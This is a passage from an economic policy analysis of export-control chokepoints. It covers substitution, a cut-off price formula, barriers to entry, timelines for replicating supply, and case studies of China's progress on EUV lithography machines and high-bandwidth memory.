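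Like the basket formula, the measures of specificity don't account for outside suppliers' capacity. They would probably class a refined metal as non-specific even if one country refined nearly all of it and buyers had no other seller. An analyst therefore has to check separately whether enough outside supply exists.

A disaster is also short, and a customer that expects its supplier back next month may prefer to wait. Under an export control with no end date, it would start looking for another source at once. A study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, cited by Elliott and Jackson, found that firms could replace one input with another to a small degree over a year, whereas Barrot and Sauvagnat's quarterly data suggest that firms could hardly do so at all. Economists who estimated what Germany would lose without Russian gas also used different elasticities for shorter and longer periods. In a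 summary on the economics site VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results extend to other interruptions at single firms, such as strikes. Applying them to an export control that stops a whole country's suppliers at once requires more extrapolation.

### Counting the alternatives

A government that needs an answer about one input by next week, too soon for a statistical study, can count the suppliers able to replace the lost one and ask how long a switch would take. Krishnan proposes that an input be eligible as a chokepoint only if fewer than three qualified alternatives exist worldwide and switching takes more than 12 months. The proposal also requires that a single country or small bloc control over 40 per cent of supply and be an adversary.

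The result of this test depends mostly on which suppliers count as "qualified". A supplier that makes the right metal but hasn't passed an aircraft manufacturer's tests is no alternative for that manufacturer this year, while a pan maker might accept its metal immediately. The count can therefore differ between two users of the same input. It also ignores quantity, so three refiners with no spare capacity still count as three alternatives. Krishnan doesn't derive the thresholds of three suppliers and 12 months from evidence, and a controller that needs only six months of disruption would want a shorter period.

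The information for such counts is hard to find. Krishnan notes that public trade statistics group products by industry, rarely identify the factory that makes a part, and arrive months or years late. He would supplement them with commercial data and require government contractors to disclose their suppliers' suppliers. Käseberg, a competition official in the German economics ministry, suggests using competition authorities' merger decisions. The authorities have already asked customers whom they could turn to and how easily rivals could expand, which is most of what the analyst wants to know. But merger decisions usually cover only about the next two years, and they leave out the possibility that a government might order a supplier to stop selling.

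American export law contains its own version of the count, the foreign availability test, which asks about source, quantity and quality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* adds a fourth criterion, availability "in fact", and defines the terms more closely than most academic work does:

- An item is "available-in-fact" if the target makes it or can get it from a third country.
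- For a country that the controls aim at, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs.
- Comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and any other attribute that was a reason for the control.

If the Bureau refuses a licence application, the exporter has 90 days to claim foreign availability. Its evidence can include foreign catalogues, photographs, witness statements and advertisements in the foreign country's media. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the Secretary agrees, the government must approve the licence or lift the control, unless it has foreign policy reasons to refuse or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. A President who overrides the finding must negotiate with the other suppliers' governments to cut off that supply.

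The test accounts for allies and for the aim of a control better than market share does. It ordinarily doesn't count an item as available to a friendly country if the seller needs a licence from a government that runs the same control alongside the United States. It also measures quantity against the aim of the control, so the three tonnes of metal a month that still reach the factory would count as sufficient if they covered its missile parts, even though the factory is seven tonnes short.

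But the criteria leave out the possibility that users do without the input or redesign their products. They also list "technological approach" among the points of comparison, which makes it hard to count a different input that does the same job in another way. They cover what foreign sources supply now, not how quickly new sources could start. The rules may have had little recent use, since the text in force in June 2026 still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, among the countries that the controls target.

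The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) uses network analysis and machine learning on trade data for chip materials to find suppliers that would be hard to replace. It searches for countries that are important to the global flow of these materials and whose exports follow an unusual pattern, on the reasoning that no other country is set up to take their place. Analysts then examine the top-ranked countries by hand for possible substitutes. The method picks out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan.

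The university team says its first results understate China's importance. That is a serious failure for a method meant to find chokepoints in these materials, so the ranking needs checking against known cases before anyone relies on it. The team also explains that trade data mislead because they record past investments and habits. A country may buy from one supplier because it must or merely because it always has. Baums made a similar objection about Chinese chip buyers. More computation on the same data cannot show which reason applies, although a past interruption in supply sometimes can. The team adds that machine learning is speeding up the search for substitute materials, so a count of alternatives may go out of date sooner than it used to.

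### The price after a full cut-off

Counts and elasticities are more useful together. An analyst who knows the controlled share, the demand elasticity and the *supply elasticity* (the percentage rise in outside supply for each 1 per cent rise in price) can estimate how much a full cut-off would raise the price and how much of the input users would still get.

Let *S* be the controlled share, *es* the supply elasticity of outside suppliers and *ed* the demand elasticity. Set the old price and the old quantity both at 1, and call the new price *p*. Before the control, outside suppliers sold 1 − *S*. At the new price they sell (1 − *S*) × *p*^*es*, and users want to buy *p*^(−*ed*). The price settles where the two quantities are equal:

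(1 − *S*) × *p*^*es* = *p*^(−*ed*)

Multiplying both sides by *p*^*ed* and dividing by 1 − *S* gives *p*^(*es* + *ed*) = 1 / (1 − *S*), and therefore:

new price ÷ old price = (1 / (1 − *S*))^(1 / (*es* + *ed*))

The basket formula assumed that outside suppliers would sell any amount at the old price. Here they sell more only if the price rises, so full furnaces in B and C give a low *es*.

The reasoning goes back to a 1981 article on market power in antitrust cases by William Landes and Richard Posner, two American scholars of law and economics. They asked how far a dominant firm could profitably raise its price above cost while smaller rivals responded. The margin, as a fraction of the price, is *S* / (*ed* + (1 − *S*) × *es*), so a large share gives little power if customers or rivals react strongly. A government that imposes a control withdraws its supply altogether instead of seeking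 the most profitable price, and the cut-off formula uses the same three quantities to calculate the effect.

Two cases show how market share can mislead. Both are illustrative, with invented numbers.

In the first market the controller has 90 per cent of supply, and both elasticities are 1. The price rises to 3.2 times its old level (10^(1/2)), and use falls to 32 per cent of its old level. In the second market the controller has 50 per cent of supply, but *es* is 0.3 and *ed* is 0.2. The price rises to 4 times its old level (2^(1/0.5)), and use falls to 76 per cent.

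The controller with half the market causes the larger price rise. Its users spend three times as much as before for three-quarters of the former quantity, while users facing the 90 per cent controller spend the same as before and get a third of the quantity. Economists commonly measure users' loss by the area beside the demand curve between the old and new prices, which is roughly what users would pay to have the old price back. That loss is 2.5 times their former spending on the input in the half-controlled market and 1.2 times in the other. Part of this loss becomes profit for suppliers other than the controller, so a target that has its own refiners loses less as a country than its factories do.

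The larger share does matter if the controller wants to reduce how much of the input people use. Use falls to (1 − *S*)^(*ed* / (*es* + *ed*)) of its old level, so for a given share the fall depends on the demand elasticity relative to the supply elasticity. The next table holds the share at 50 per cent and the supply elasticity at 0.3, and varies only the demand elasticity.

| Demand elasticity | Price | Quantity used | Total spending |
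| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7.2 times | 91% | 6.6 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 76% | 3 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 59% | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 55% | 0.7 times |

Elastic demand therefore weakens a control meant to hurt the target, because users who can easily do without the input won't pay much to keep it, and a government facing a 40 per cent price rise has little reason to concede. But it strengthens a control meant only to reduce use. A government that restricts a chemical used to make illegal drugs wants buyers to stop buying when the price rises, but with a demand elasticity of 0.05 they mostly continue, at 7.2 times the price.

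Elastic demand elsewhere in the economy makes denial harder if the target's government can direct the remaining metal, because other users cut back and leave more for the activity that the controller wants to stop. If missiles need a tenth of the old quantity, the target can supply its missile makers in both cases above, where total use falls to 32 per cent and 76 per cent of its old level respectively. With both elasticities at 1, the controller would have to control 99 per cent of supply to cut total use to a tenth.

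The formula can also be used to estimate the two elasticities from an observed price rise. Krishnan reports that Chinese exports of germanium, another metal used in electronics, fell by 60 per cent after Beijing's restrictions, and that prices rose by 400 per cent, to five times their old level. If buyers abroad had got all their germanium from China, the elasticities would have to add up to about 0.57. If they got some of it elsewhere, they lost less than 60 per cent of their supply, so the sum must be lower. Panic buying may also have raised the price, in which case users were more flexible than this estimate suggests.

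Krishnan also adds supply and demand responses together, as the formula does, because a gap closes whether producers make more or users need less. His first number is the percentage by which producers raised output within six months in a past crisis, and his second is the share of consumption that users could cut in 180 days. Neither is divided by the change in price, so they are not elasticities in the usual sense and don't belong in the formula's exponent. They are useful for estimating how much of a shortfall a country could cover.

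Several of the formula's assumptions fail in practice. It assumes that each elasticity stays constant however far the price moves. If both elasticities were 0.05, losing half the supply would raise the price 1,024 times, but most users would have closed long before the price rose that far. The formula also assumes that the price settles at once, whereas in the short run that Elliott and Jackson describe, contracts keep prices from moving and factories stand idle.

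The formula is easiest to misuse when a control covers only one buyer. If A refuses to sell to the factory in D but goes on selling to everybody else, the refiners in B and C can send D the seven tonnes and let A supply their old customers, without any furnace producing more. Outside supply to D is then very elastic even when every furnace in the world is running at capacity, and the price hardly rises. The formula suits a controller that withdraws its supply from the whole market, or a target so large that other sellers can't redirect enough to it.

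Both elasticities also grow with time, though not necessarily at the same rate. If each grew by the 2.6 times that Boehm and colleagues' estimates imply for trade, the price in the half-controlled market would fall from 4 times to 1.7 times its old level. The quantity used would stay at 76 per cent, because the ratio between the elasticities would be the same. By then, a control meant to raise costs would have lost most of its effect, while one meant to reduce use would be as effective as in the first year. Use would recover only if the elasticity of outside supply grew by a larger factor than that of demand.

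### Substitutes for a controlled AI chip

The four responses also apply to a developer of AI models that can no longer buy advanced chips. It can buy another maker's chips, if any are good enough. The foreign availability test covers this case, but advertised speed is a poor measure of comparable quality. Programs written for one company's chips usually need changes to run well on another's, so the analyst should also count the months of engineering this takes and measure how fast the programs run afterwards.

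Using a larger number of older chips is the closest option to switching to a different input. As an invented example, suppose one new chip does as much training work as four older ones. A developer that had planned to use 10,000 new chips would need 40,000 old ones if they worked together perfectly. But chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from each other. If that wastes a fifth of the older cluster's time, the developer needs 50,000, and if each old chip draws as much power as a new one, the electricity bill is five times as high. To assess a real case, the analyst has to compare the time and total cost of the same training run on both clusters, including electricity and networking, and find out whether the target owns enough older chips or can still buy them.

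Rented computing lets a developer use the forbidden chips without owning them, as Dallas pointed out about data centres outside China. The hourly price of a rented chip is easy to find but misleading by itself, because a large training run needs thousands of linked chips for weeks. A better measure is the largest linked block that a provider beyond the controller's reach would rent to the developer, along with its price and waiting time. If the controller's rules also cover renting, the controlled share should include the data centres whose owners must obey those rules.

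Training AI models more efficiently is equivalent to redesigning a product to use less of a controlled input. Analysts can measure it by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations that chips perform) that a developer needs to reach a fixed standard of performance, and by how fast that number falls from year to year. To judge whether efficiency gains offset a control, they have to separate methods that everybody can use from methods that only the target has. Shared methods help the target reach a given standard sooner, but they also help the controller's developers, so they do less to close the gap between the two.

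Statistics on chip sales don't show whether a target has responded to a control by giving up low-value uses. Developers use chips both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, and a government can order them to put training first. The analyst therefore needs to know how the target divides its chip-hours between the two. If the largest training run takes a tenth of the country's chip-hours, a control that removes two-thirds of them can leave that run untouched while customers wait longer for answers. Such a control would succeed if its aim was to slow the spread of AI services, but not if its aim was to stop the training run.

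## What would a new supplier need, and how long would it take?

If the refiners in countries B and C have no idle furnaces, the factory in country D has to wait for someone to build a new refinery. How long it waits depends on the builder's barriers to entry. Enough money removes some of these barriers within weeks, but others take years however much the builder spends. An analyst has to tell the two kinds apart to estimate how long a control will hurt.

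### The barriers and how to measure them

Capital is a barrier only if the entrant can't get it back. A refinery that costs $400 million to build and would sell for $100 million second-hand puts $300 million at risk. The analyst can get both figures from construction budgets for similar plants and resale prices for their equipment. Suppose the refinery earns an extra $100 million a year while A's control lasts and nothing extra afterwards. Leaving interest aside, it has to run for three years under the control to recover the $300 million. If it takes four years to build, its owner has to believe before starting that the control will last seven. A controller that occasionally lifts its restrictions can therefore deter private entrants. Krishnan notes that China suspended its ban on gallium exports in November 2025, but only for a year, which makes it hard for an investor in a gallium plant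 to predict future restrictions.

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a plant's cost per tonne is close to its lowest. Engineers' cost estimates and the size of the plants that firms choose to build both give a rough figure. The analyst compares it with the demand the entrant could serve. If a refinery becomes cheap to run only at 50 tonnes a month, the factory's ten tonnes won't support one, and the entrant needs other customers, perhaps abroad. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects new supplies of dysprosium and terbium, two of the heavier rare earths, to grow more slowly than those of lithium or nickel, partly because their markets are small.

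Practical know-how is what people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down. The most useful measure of it is the *yield*, the fraction of output that meets the specification. The analyst compares the entrant's yield with the established supplier's and checks how fast earlier entrants raised theirs. Established suppliers can lose know-how too. Krishnan describes how the American company Raytheon, which had not built a new Stinger anti-aircraft missile for about 20 years, brought back retired employees to teach its staff. A former Raytheon president put the time from contract to first missiles at 30 months.

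The analyst counts the patents still in force that cover steps the entrant can't avoid, and records when they expire, where they apply and whether the owner would sell a licence. Patents are probably the weakest barrier during a control, because the target's government can let its own firms copy the invention, and the patent is a public description of how the invention works. But patents can still keep the entrant out of export markets, which makes it harder to reach an efficient scale.

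Customers also have to test and approve a new supplier's product. The analyst can measure how long this takes by counting the months from first sample to first approved order in earlier cases. Krishnan suggests that a government could shorten a switch from 18 months to 90 days by paying a backup supplier's approval costs in advance.

The new refinery may need something that A controls, such as a chemical or a special furnace. The analyst has to list the refinery's inputs and estimate what share of each one A controls and how long it would take to replicate. Sometimes the analyst has to do the same for the inputs to those inputs. The United States stopped making the explosive TNT in 1986 and for decades bought it from Russia and Ukraine. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American shell factory could have run short of explosive even if it had money, workers and steel.

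Finally, established suppliers can cut their prices to ruin an entrant. To judge this risk, the analyst compares A's running cost per tonne with the entrant's full cost, and checks whether A has spare capacity and whether its refiners have cut prices this way before. The danger comes when A lifts the control, because it can't undercut anyone in a market it refuses to serve. In rare earths, Western companies developed the main refining methods decades ago, and Camba attributes much of their failure to expand to cheap, reliable Chinese imports.

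### What a state can and can't buy

A private company enters a market only if it expects a profit. A government can write off the capital and cover the losses of an undersized plant. It can also guarantee a price that no foreign rival can undercut and tell domestic customers to accept the product, but its engineers still have to learn how to make the product.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is trying to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that they can feed data quickly to an AI processor. According to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report published by The Standard in October 2026, CXMT plans limited production of an advanced type called HBM3E, although only about 20 to 30 per cent of what it makes is usable. The figure at SK Hynix, the South Korean market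 leader, is about 70 per cent.

At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to make four stacks for each one it can sell, while SK Hynix makes fewer than one and a half. A company that depended on profit would probably wait. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese makers of AI processors can't get enough memory, and the government wants their products to replace Nvidia's.

The state can cover the cost of wasting three stacks out of four, but a low yield also limits output. A production line that starts 1,000 stacks a month delivers 250 at a yield of 25 per cent and 700 at a yield of 70 per cent. CXMT could match SK Hynix's output by building nearly three times as many lines, but American controls restrict the machines it can buy.

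Money does buy some know-how indirectly. It can keep a loss-making factory running so that workers get practice, and a government can use it to hire people who already know the job. China has hired such people to work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a December 2025 Reuters investigation into a secret prototype in Shenzhen. The team behind it included former ASML engineers, who copied parts of the company's designs. The team also used components from second-hand machines.

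Hiring and spending have limits as well. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, points out that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never managed to make an EUV machine. He calls EUV "not a technology you can brute-force your way into". The article also reports that the cost of making advanced chips on older machines is putting CXMT and SMIC under growing financial pressure, so even state-backed Chinese firms can't ignore losses indefinitely.

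### Timely, likely and sufficient

Competition authorities face a similar question when two rivals want to merge. The companies may argue that higher prices would attract new firms, which would bring prices down again. American authorities accept this argument only if entry would be "timely, likely, and sufficient in its magnitude, character, and scope", according to the US Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, a chapter of the merger guidelines.

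Entry is timely if the new firm replaces the lost competition before customers feel the loss. The target of a control needs a new supplier before its stock runs out. To a controller that wants only a two-year lead, entry matters if it happens within those two years.

Merger authorities judge whether entry is likely by asking why a merger would attract firms that were not already planning to enter. Similarly, someone analysing a control should be able to say who would build the refinery, who would pay for it and what price they expect once the control ends.

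Entry is sufficient if the newcomer matches at least one of the merging firms in scale, strength and durability. For the factory in D, the newcomer would have to be a refiner that can supply seven tonnes of usable metal a month and intends to stay in business.

Suppose three firms could refine the metal, and the factory's warehouse holds 14 tonnes, enough to cover two months of missing supply. The first firm could open a full-sized refinery in four years. The second could convert a plant it already owns in a few weeks, but it expects the control to end by spring and doesn't want to pay for the conversion. The third is a recycler that already produces half a tonne a month and can't grow. The first would be too late, the second is unlikely to start and the third is too small. A list of barriers might still suggest that the factory has several alternatives, because each firm faces low barriers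 by some measure.

The test gives only a yes or a no, so it is too blunt to use alone. The recycler fails it, but its half a tonne a month still reduces the factory's loss.

The Department is also deliberately sceptical about entry, stating that in most industries it takes too long to prevent the harm from a merger. This scepticism protects customers, because the merging firms are the ones claiming that new rivals will come. A government planning a control, however, is tempted to expect slow entry because that makes its control look stronger. If it borrows the Department's scepticism, it will overrate its own power. It would do better to presume that a replacement will arrive and then look for evidence of delay. A government worried about being the target of a control has good reason to keep the Department's presumption.

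### Estimating the date

An engineer would start by listing the steps and finding the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Suppose permits for a refinery take 12 months and construction takes another 18. The furnaces take 24 months to arrive but can be ordered on the first day. Once the building and the furnaces are ready, the owner needs six months to get the plant running properly, and the factory needs six more to approve the metal. The critical path is 12 + 18 + 6 + 6, or 42 months. If the government cuts the permit stage by ten months, the building is ready in month 20, but the furnaces still arrive in month 24, so the total falls by only six months, to 36.

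This method tends to give dates that are too early, because it leaves out steps that nobody thought of and usually assumes that each test succeeds the first time. If a plan has ten steps in a row and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 per cent. The dates can also be too late, because a government in an emergency can overlap steps that companies normally take one at a time. The durations are most reliable when they come from a recent project by someone competent. TSMC, a leading chip manufacturer from Taiwan, committed to an advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and started production there in late 2024, according to Krishnan. A less experienced company is unlikely to be much quicker.

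An analyst can also ask how long earlier entrants took. In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS used this approach to estimate China's progress on EUV. *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that they judged from Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers, that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004. That was 15 years before ASML began making EUV machines in volume. UBS concluded that China was unlikely to have a workable alternative within ten years.

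Past cases can make the time a new supplier needs look too long or too short. ASML's history may suggest too long a wait, because ASML had to find out whether EUV lithography was possible, whereas a follower knows that it is and can take a machine apart. But ASML could also buy the best components in the world, which a Chinese maker can't. Firms that gave up, such as Nikon and Canon, have no completion date, and an average that leaves them out will be too short. Patents are also an uncertain guide to progress, because a secret state project may publish very few.

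Expert forecasts can account for things that neither method captures, but many of the people who know most have a stake in the answer. ASML and its mirror supplier Zeiss sell to China and oppose tighter controls. Their executives also have reason to reassure investors that no rival is close.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese chip technology. According to Jacobs, ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that the Shenzhen team had apparently already reached. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn on an example of overestimation. China announced a machine for an older type of lithography a few years ago, and Ahn has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

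Official target dates are forecasts by people with an even stronger stake in the outcome. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity helps them raise money. Ahn thinks China also announces prototypes to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. A target can motivate engineers and still be a poor prediction. An analyst should usually treat it as the earliest possible date, although a government that wants to hide its progress might announce a late one.

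Another weakness of estimates made before a control is that the control changes how hard the target tries. Clayton and colleagues used large language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research and development at home. A forecast based on the earlier level of effort will therefore tend to overestimate how long replication takes.

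It is hard to estimate how much export controls speed up a new supplier. The earnings calls show that companies spent more, but not that they finished sooner. Executives at ASML and Zeiss claim that restrictions speed up Chinese innovation, but their companies would lose sales if restrictions tightened. *The Limits of Leverage* (guywj) argues that a control can wear down the controller's own lead, because ASML improves its machines by working closely with a few leading customers. But controls also deprive the entrant of tools, parts and foreign colleagues that would have helped it. An analyst can account for the extra effort by calculating the critical path with a normal budget and again with an emergency budget, shortening only the steps that more money can speed up. Expert estimates are more useful if the analyst asks for separate dates for the first prototype, the first sale and the year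 when output covers half the target's needs.

### Stock cover and the length of the shortage

Once the analyst has the dates, the loss is simple to calculate. Suppose a target buys everything from one controller and holds 12 months of stock. After the cut-off, new suppliers meet half its need from month 36 and all of it from month 60. The target uses its stock for the first 12 months, then gets nothing until month 36, so it loses 24 months' worth of supply. From month 36 to month 60 it gets half its need and loses another 12 months' worth, for a total of 36.

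If the same target with the same stock finds a full replacement at month 18, it loses only 6 months' worth. Neither calculation uses the controller's share of the world market. The results are the same whether that share is 55 or 95 per cent, as long as the target bought everything from the controller and can find no other supplier before those dates.

The target's own dependence does affect the result. If outside suppliers keep delivering part of what it needs, and the rest returns all at once, then in months' worth of supply:

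loss = controlled share × months until replacement − stock cover

If the answer is below zero, the target loses nothing. The table uses 12 months of stock cover throughout.

| Controlled share | Replacement at month 18 | Replacement at month 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 18 |
| 100% | 6 | 48 |

A controller that cuts off half the supply for 60 months causes a shortfall three times as large as one that cuts off all of it for 18 months.

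How long stocks last varies widely between users of the same input. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, and that American government stockpiles could keep some defence production going for several months. Ford, by contrast, closed a factory within weeks of China's controls in 2025. An estimate of a control's effect based on the industry's average stock would miss these differences.

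### Krishnan's supply response

To measure how far producers expand in a crisis, Krishnan takes monthly output at the start, *Q₀*, and six months later, *Q₆*, and calculates the supply response:

β₆ = (*Q₆* − *Q₀*) / *Q₀*

He then reduces the figure if the price has risen. The maximum tolerable price rise is 200 per cent for weapons, 100 per cent for goods that hospitals and other large institutions buy, and 50 per cent for goods with many private buyers. If the price has risen by half the limit, the response halves, and if it has reached the limit, the response is zero. He chose these limits for illustration.

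His main example is the American effort to make more 155-millimetre artillery shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Congress provided nearly $5 billion, and the Army wanted more than 100,000 shells a month.

| Date | Shells a month | Multiple of pre-war output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the war | 14,500 | 1 |
| August 2022 | 15,200 | 1.05 |
| October 2023 | 28,000 | 1.9 |
| September 2024 | 40,000 | 2.8 |

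The supply response at six months was about 0.05, or 0.046 after adjusting for the price of a shell, which rose by only about 15 per cent in the first year. Output then stayed at around 40,000 until at least the middle of 2025, and the Army moved its target date from October 2025 to the middle of 2026. Krishnan blames physical limits. The United States had no TNT production of its own and relied partly on imported propellant, and manufacturers had to train workers from scratch. The Army did not sign a contract for an American TNT plant until November 2024.

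The August 2022 figure is a weak test of whether money can overcome limits on physical capacity. Most of the extra funding arrived in mid-2022 or later, so the figure shows roughly what existing factories could produce before the money had time to work. The later figures are much better evidence for Krishnan's argument. With billions of dollars and more than two years, producers reached 40 per cent of the target. They also nearly tripled their output, which could not have been predicted from a six-month measure.

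Shells also differ from most controlled inputs because the Army wanted seven times its pre-war output, while a target that has lost a supplier usually needs only the amount it had before. But the target may be starting from nothing, which makes *Q₀* zero and the formula useless. Krishnan instead estimates the share of American demand that new domestic plants could meet within six months: about 5 per cent for rare-earth magnets, 2 per cent for advanced logic chips, and 1 per cent for gallium and germanium, which would come from recycling and stocks. These percentages are more useful than β₆ to an analyst of input controls. Estimates for 12 and 36 months would be more useful still, because many stocks have run out by then.

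The price adjustment can also hide a real increase in supply. American output of N95 masks rose from about 45 million a month to 150 million by August 2020, a response of 2.3. Hospitals got more masks, although they paid far too much for them. Krishnan's adjusted figure is still zero, because prices rose at least fivefold.

### How close China is to making EUV machines

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a very short wavelength. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so extremely precise mirrors direct it onto the silicon in a vacuum. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that ASML worked on the light source with American and German partners for more than 20 years. Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and Ahn says that even ASML could not build the machine without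 them. A Chinese maker therefore has to replicate the work of several suppliers as well as ASML's.

ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*, a Chinese news item from November 2026. Each machine costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML has never sold one to China.

The Shenzhen prototype, finished in early 2025, can generate EUV light, but the Tribune reported in October 2026 that it had not yet produced a working chip. Around the same time, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed its own EUV light source. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, about 3 per cent of the roughly 500 watts a commercial machine needs. It also claims about 90 per cent of the components are Chinese.

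Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that Langdao didn't switch the device on at the trade fair. The company also seems to have measured the power at the hot tin, before some of the light is lost in the system that collects it. ASML's early demonstration machines used sources of about 10 watts in 2007, measured after that loss, and one of its suppliers reached about 40 watts in 2013. Going by power alone, Langdao would be roughly where ASML was in 2007 or a few years later, which isn't far from UBS's estimate of 2004. The measurements are too different for a more exact comparison.

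Published forecasts of when China will succeed differ by more than a decade. Langdao's dates and the last three in the table come from adding each forecaster's number of years to 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the Shenzhen machine | 2028 |
| People close to that project | The same | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Commercial version of its light source | 2029 to 2031 |
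| UBS | Workable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Not before about 2036 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | Machine fit for high-volume production | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Frank Rohmund, head of Zeiss's chip division | Chinese EUV machines | About 2041 |

In *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, Kyriasoglou and Engle report that Rohmund called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" and added that China's progress was hard to measure. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves Chinese chip technology 10 to 15 years behind. His estimate describes the present gap, which a follower could take more or less time to close.

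Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates are for different events. The early dates are for a first chip or a single component, and the late ones are mostly for a machine that a factory can run all day. China could produce a few chips on a domestic EUV machine in 2030 and still have no useful volume in 2036. A controller worried about a handful of chips for a weapon would use the earlier date, and one worried about hundreds of thousands of AI processors would use the later.

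The late forecasts are most convincing about the gap between a first chip and mass production, because a machine with no reported chips in late 2026 has little time left to meet a 2028 target. But the forecasters were less accurate about the first prototype, so 15 years looks more like a slow case than a central estimate.

China has moved faster on immersion lithography, an older method that uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. Chinese factories already depend on these machines, which cost close to $90 million each from ASML. Lianhe Zaobao cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that a three-year-old Shanghai company was leading production of a domestic version, and UBS expects China to make such machines in volume within two to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* notes that Chinese companies already mass-produce world-class machines for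 other steps, such as etching and cleaning. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry figure who expects China's lithography companies to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. He doesn't specify EUV, so his dates are better read as consistent with UBS's forecast for DUV machines than as contradicting its forecast for EUV machines.

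Older machines also give China a partial replacement for EUV in the meantime. A factory can print one fine layer by splitting it into several coarser patterns and exposing the silicon once for each. According to Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the industry's rule of thumb is that three of these exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and EUV is cheaper when a layer needs four or more. Every extra exposure also has to line up with the others, so defects accumulate. In the duration example, this means the target has some supply long before month 60, but at a higher cost and with a poorer product.

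### How close China is to making high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory has been easier to start making than EUV machines, partly because it doesn't need the newest lithography. In 2024, the Tom's Hardware article *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a Taiwanese report that CXMT had begun mass production of an early type, HBM2, about two years sooner than expected. The report didn't include yields.

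Later evidence suggests that yields are now the main obstacle. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian article from September citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun, puts the initial yield of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 at 25 to 30 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of those stacks pass the final tests, so the overall yield is 18 to 21 per cent. Stacking the memory chips and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical holes is a bigger problem than the individual chips, since one defect can ruin the whole stack.

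Small differences in the success rate of each layer cause large differences in the yield of a stack. If each of eight layers has an 84 per cent chance of going right, and failures are independent, the whole stack works about 25 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per layer, it works about 72 per cent of the time. CXMT may therefore need only a modest improvement at each step to approach SK Hynix's yield. CXMT's yield could rise quickly, or stay low for years if one step is hard to improve.

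By October 2026 CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers of AI processors and expected to start limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said the memory's performance in tests was closer to that of SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, among the companies testing it. If they approve it, they could use it in commercial processors as early as 2027.

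CXMT still makes very little HBM by world standards. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron took practically all HBM revenue, with rounded shares of 50, 33 and 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research. CXMT had 10 per cent of the revenue from ordinary DRAM, so its difficulty is specific to the stacked product. Buyers in China pay several times the normal price for restricted HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' sources, which suggests that domestic production is still far short of demand.

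CXMT had begun developing HBM3E by the time the United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024. If limited production starts on schedule, the company's first output will come about two years after that change. Becoming an adequate source will take longer, and how much longer depends on what buyers need. If HBM3E is good enough for a processor designer, CXMT must raise its yield and build enough production lines. Matching the best foreign processors would require newer memory, and Samsung was already selling HBM4 and sending out samples of its successor in July 2026.

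## Do these measures explain past supply cut-offs better than market share?

If substitutes, demand and the time to replicate matter more than market share, they should explain past supply cut-offs better. Six cut-offs left enough evidence for a rough test: the American bombing of German ball-bearing factories in 1943 and 1944, the closure of two suppliers to illegal drug makers in 1995, the end of Russian gas deliveries to Germany in 2022, and three Chinese restrictions on metals.

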